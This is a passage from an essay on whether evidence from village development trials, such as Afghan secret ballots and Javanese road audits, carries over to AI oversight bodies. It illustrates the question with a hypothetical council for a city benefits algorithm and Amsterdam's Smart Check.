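Williams proposes a method called mechanism mapping. The designer of a policy first writes down how it is supposed to work, from the money and staff it needs to the effects it should have. Beside each step, the designer lists what must be true of the place for that step to lead to the next. The designer then checks these assumptions in the new place, using anything from official statistics to interviews. A false assumption shows where the policy is likely to fail and which part to change.

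The economists Mary Ann Bates and Rachel Glennerster describe a similar method in *The Generalizability Puzzle* (Stanford Social Innovation Review). They ask what the theory behind a program is, whether local conditions fit it, how strong the evidence is for the human behavior it relies on, and whether anyone can run the program well in the new place.

Their research network, J-PAL, used this approach in Rwanda, where the government was interested in an HIV program from Kenya. In the Kenyan program, eighth graders watched a short video and saw figures showing that HIV was more common among older men than younger ones. Over the next year, the number of girls who became pregnant by older men fell by more than 60 percent. The theory was that girls would avoid older men once they learned that these men were more likely to have HIV.

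A two-week survey in Rwanda found that most girls already knew this. But students greatly overestimated how common HIV was. 42 percent thought that more than a fifth of men in their twenties had it, when the true rate among men aged 25 to 29 was 1.7 percent. Accurate statistics might therefore have made unprotected sex seem safer, so J-PAL advised against the program without needing another trial.

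The same reasoning can justify using evidence from very different places. A tutoring program for Chicago high school boys drew partly on trials in Kenya and India. In all three places, some students had fallen years behind while their teachers had reasons to keep teaching the official curriculum. A randomized trial of the Chicago program then found large gains in math. So the differences between a village and an AI panel are not enough to dismiss the village evidence, though the Chicago researchers tested the idea again before relying on it.

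### How often similar studies agree

Studies of the same kind of program often disagree. *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (Vivalt, 2020) covered 635 papers on 20 types of development program. It found that effects varied widely and that programs run by governments had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities. Collins reports in *Generalisability* that using one study's result to predict whether a similar study would find a positive or negative effect was right only 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. Predictions of the effect's size were typically off by about 249 percent.

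Some programs were much more predictable than others. In slides with slightly different overall figures, Vivalt (2019) reported that predictions about the direction of the effect were right at least 90 percent of the time for bed nets on malaria and for conditional cash payments on school enrollment. Predictions for most outcomes of microfinance and financial training were only slightly better than chance. Sampling error accounted for 9 percent of the variation in results, so small samples explain little of it.

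None of the 20 program types was a rule for running a committee, so these figures are only a rough guide. A bed net works much the same way wherever mosquitoes carry malaria, but the effect of a loan depends on the borrower and the local economy. Committee rules probably resemble loans more than bed nets, because they work through the choices of people who may try to get around them. Voting, for example, changed the choice of general projects in Afghanistan but hardly changed it in Indonesia.

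Williams also warns that policymakers often run their first experiments in the most favorable places, which makes a policy look better than it will be elsewhere. Many of the village trials instead took place during or just after a war. Casey argues that village programs could have larger effects in easier places, because projects run more smoothly there, or smaller effects, because another road or well adds less where people already have several.

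### A council for a city's benefits system

To illustrate mechanism mapping, suppose a city uses an algorithm to decide which benefits applications to investigate, and sets up a 20-member council to oversee it. Twelve members are residents, half of whom live on benefits. Four come from charities that receive city grants, two are caseworkers, and two are academics. The welfare department runs the algorithm and holds all the data.

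The city wants to borrow three results from villages. Secret ballots weakened the elite's influence over projects in Afghanistan. Less wheat went missing there when the elected council had a clear mandate to distribute it than when its role was vague. And certain audits reduced missing expenditures in Java. This table lists what each result probably depended on and whether the same is true of the 20-member council:

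| Village result | What it probably depended on | In the 20-member council |
|---|---|---|
| Secret ballot | Leaders and ordinary people wanted different things | Probably holds |
| | People could suffer for opposing leaders openly | Holds for some members |
| | The ballot gave the choice to many more people | Fails |
| | Voters could judge the options | Unknown |
| Clear mandate | Several authorities could claim the same task | Holds |
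| | The body in charge could do the job without its rivals | Fails |
| | Rivals accepted its mandate | Unknown |
| Certain audit | Officials believed the auditors would come | Holds if the city guarantees the money |
| | Auditors could measure the problem | Holds in part |
| | Officials could fix the problem if they wanted to | Holds for misconduct, fails for accidental bias |
| | The findings reached people with power over the officials | Holds if elected politicians receive them |

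The case for the secret ballot weakens the most. The Afghan referendums hid people's votes but also moved the decision from a council of about 16 people to all the adults in the village, so the trial can't show how much of the effect came from secrecy alone. A secret vote among 20 members would protect a member whose charity depends on a city grant. But it would also stop residents from checking how their representatives had voted, and a unanimous result would still reveal everyone's vote.

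A closer copy of the Afghan rule would let everyone on benefits vote, which in Amsterdam would have meant about 35,000 people at the end of 2024. It is unclear how well they could judge the options. A villager knows where a proposed well would go, but a benefit recipient would need to know how often the algorithm was wrong and about whom.

The case for a clear mandate applies better to AI bodies, because AI projects also have several authorities with overlapping roles. Amsterdam consulted its data protection officer, a personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte about its welfare algorithm, Smart Check. According to the Pulitzer Center investigation, all three approved it, but the Participation Council told the city to stop. Nobody had decided whose answer counted most, so the city could go ahead with the other three approvals. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024)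 later credited the Participation Council with "valuable input" on the algorithm's design and use.

However, Afghan leaders needed little more than the wheat and their knowledge of their neighbors. The 20-member council would depend on the welfare department for error rates and case files, so a mandate would achieve little without a right to that information. The wheat trial does not show whether the department would respect such a right.

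Audits that are certain to happen would probably work in the city too, but partly because they find faults, not only because they deter misconduct. The Javanese road teams knew when they were stealing, so the threat of an audit could make them stop. The staff who built Smart Check were trying to remove bias, and it reappeared in the pilot in a form they had not expected. An audit can find this kind of fault, but the threat of an audit can't prevent it, because nobody knows the fault is there.

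Auditors also need to agree on what they are measuring. Engineers can weigh the gravel from a hole in a road, but researchers have proposed dozens of mathematical definitions of fairness, and an algorithm that meets one may have to violate another. Amsterdam chose a definition that spreads wrongful investigations evenly across groups. If the welfare department in the example chose the definition, it could influence the result before the auditors arrived, so the council should choose it instead.

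In other ways, auditing an algorithm is easier than auditing a road. Olken's engineers had to estimate how much sand had blown away, while an auditor with the right data can rerun old applications through the same algorithm. Journalists did this with several versions of Smart Check and confirmed that the first one was biased against migrants. Independent checks are valuable because the people responsible for a system may judge it too early. The city stated in the Algorithm Register that the model could choose applications for investigation better than staff, but the journalists found no such advantage in the pilot.

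Williams argues that each change made to adapt a rule to a new place makes the original evidence less relevant, so an official from abroad should usually change less than someone who knows the place well. But an AI body cannot copy a village rule exactly, so its designers have to rely more on their own judgment than the precise trial results might suggest.

### Where AI bodies differ from village committees

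The village evidence probably understates the damage capture does, because elites in places such as Indonesia were hardly richer than their neighbors. The gap between a large AI company and the people its systems affect is much wider. Even within a city the gap can be wide, as it was between Oakland's volunteer commission and its police department.

The evidence on public monitoring is also too hopeful for AI bodies, because monitoring AI takes more technical knowledge. Few villagers in Java could tell how much gravel was in a road, and still fewer people can tell whether a developer has tested a model properly. But other kinds of knowledge matter too. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes research in which people who did not receive benefits overestimated how much recipients trusted AI, even when rewarded for realistic answers. A panel of experts could make the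 same mistake. Members of Amsterdam's Participation Council did not need to understand the algorithm's mathematics to object to the use of applicants' ages. Village evidence may be a reasonable guide to questions like that one.

How widely an AI system spreads its harms also matters. Amsterdam hoped Smart Check would save €2.4 million a year, or less than €3 per resident, while a wrongly flagged applicant could wait longer for money to live on. Public monitoring may therefore work better against harms that fall on individuals than most of it did in Java, where results were weak. It would work less well than in Java against the risk that a powerful model escapes human control, because that risk extends to people in countries with no seat on the body that oversees the developer. Most of the people who would use a village road could at least attend the meeting about it.

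The evidence on audits also overstates how well they would work where a company can influence the government that audits it. The auditors in Java worked for the national government, and ordinary village heads had little power over it. A large AI company can lobby the officials who write audit rules and offer them jobs, and those officials may depend on the company for expertise. The Javanese trial applies better to a national agency auditing a city's welfare department.

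A company can also threaten to leave, which a village head can't easily do. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Two days later, he said it had no plans to leave. The EU is a large market, so leaving would have been costly. A small city has less power over a major developer, so village findings overstate what its oversight body could demand. But if several suppliers offer similar systems, the city can threaten to switch.

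Communities can sometimes withhold something companies want, too. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) describes how Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and labeled 300 hours of their language over 10 days in 2018. They refused to give the recordings to outside companies and set their own rules for using them. This gave them more bargaining power than most advisory panel members have, because the companies could not easily get the same data elsewhere.

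The village evidence may overstate the risk of capture in AI bodies in one important respect. Many villagers depend on powerful neighbors for land, loans or work, and will meet them again the next day. A randomly chosen member of a citizens' assembly rarely depends on an AI developer in this way, and may also have access to courts and a free press. Such a person can object at much less risk than a villager who challenges a chief. Charities and academics who hope for a developer's funding have less of this advantage.

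### Research on regulators and citizens' assemblies

Research on industries that capture their regulators seems in some ways a better fit for AI, because it concerns companies, lobbyists and officials rather than headmen and farmers. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and serves mainly to benefit it. Dickinson draws on this work to warn about large technology companies.

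The main weakness of this research is that it includes few randomized trials. Researchers usually can't tell what a rule would have looked like without lobbying, and a rule that benefits an industry may also benefit the public. Dickinson's article relies mainly on history and theory, so it can explain why capture might happen but not how often it does.

One exception is *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman 2016), an experiment in which a political organization requested meetings between its members and 191 congressional offices. Randomly chosen offices learned that the people attending were donors. Senior officials in those offices were three to four times as likely to make themselves available as those in the other offices. This is strong evidence that donors get better access, though access alone does not prove capture.

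Public deliberation is closer in form to AI panels than village development programs are, and some research on it also uses random assignment. *Field experiment evidence of substantive, attributional, and behavioral persuasion by members of Congress in online town halls* (Minozzi, Neblo and colleagues, 2015) covers 20 meetings between American politicians and their constituents. All but one were small, averaging about 20 people. Participants moved toward the politician's view of the issue under discussion, thought better of the politician and were more likely to vote for them.

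This is a more direct warning for a council of 20 people than anything from the village trials. A company executive who spends an hour with the members might win them over in the same way. But the politicians may simply have had good arguments, and the meetings don't show what happens when members also hear from an opponent, as they usually do in a citizens' assembly.

Case studies of AI bodies come from the most similar setting, but their lessons can be hard to transfer. Pandey and Saxena attribute Oakland's partial success to the commission's independence from the police and to the law's preset rules on approval, evidence and yearly reports. They argue that other places could reproduce each of these conditions without Oakland's history of activism. By 2021, 25 jurisdictions had passed similar laws. But Oakland's rules came out of a campaign against a surveillance center at the city's port,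 and a local privacy group had legal expertise. Another city might have nobody able to sue when the police withheld documents. Pandey and Saxena acknowledge that researchers still need to find out how to create these conditions elsewhere.

The village trials are still useful because they show what happens when someone changes a rule while the same powerful people stay in place. Research on regulation is a better guide to what companies are likely to try. A designer could use that research to list ways a company might get around a rule, then use the village trials to judge which rules have been hardest to evade.

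### Earlier comparisons with development

AI researchers have drawn on development before, mostly for its history. Birhane and colleagues criticize AI research for often ignoring the lessons of earlier participatory projects. One of their examples is British colonial rule in Africa in the 1920s. Officials governed through local chiefs, which made their orders appear to have local support. Sierra Leone's paramount chiefs belonged to a similar system. Birhane and colleagues also argue that consultations run by private companies cannot replace democratic politics.

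They warn that participation may bring gradual benefits, such as new skills or a sense of empowerment, that standard measures miss, so it can look like a waste of money. This concern is reasonable and applies to the village trials too, but the village researchers went well beyond standard measures. They watched who spoke at meetings, tested whether people shared power when no donor required it, and in Sierra Leone returned 11 years after the program began. They generally found little lasting change in who held power. They may still have missed a subtler benefit, but they probably would have noticed a large shift in power.

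*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* draws on international development, politics and technology design to build a framework for judging participation in AI. Its questions are why a project needs participation, what participants can decide, who takes part and how. Economists have asked similar questions about village committees, but the framework is based on theories of participation rather than trial results. The paper also reports interviews with 12 researchers, which showed that AI projects sometimes used stand-ins for the people affected, including algorithms, because they lacked time and money. Village programs had a similar problem when they relied on a headman to describe what his neighbors wanted.

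Most of what researchers know about AI oversight bodies comes from documents, interviews and journalism. Nobody randomly assigned the rules of Amsterdam's Participation Council, Oakland's privacy commission or Meta's Oversight Board. Citizens' assemblies choose their members by lottery, which can make an assembly resemble the population but does not create a second group, as a randomized trial would, to show what would have happened under other rules.

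Randomizing whole bodies would be difficult because there are so few of them. Suppose all 25 jurisdictions with surveillance laws joined a trial, and researchers randomly assigned about half of them a new rule. By a standard calculation, the trial would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if it were about 1.1 standard deviations or larger. For the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, which is still much larger than those in the Afghan wheat trial, researchers would need about 350 jurisdictions.

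Randomizing decisions within one body is more practical. Amsterdam's pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications in a few months. A city could tell its caseworkers that auditors would recheck every flagged application in randomly chosen weeks and only a few in the other weeks. An independent team would then review a sample from all the weeks to measure errors the same way throughout. This would test whether caseworkers are more careful when they know that every flagged application will be rechecked. It would not show whether the welfare department had captured the council, but the council could run a similar test on its own work, for example by having an independent adviser review a random half of the department's proposals.
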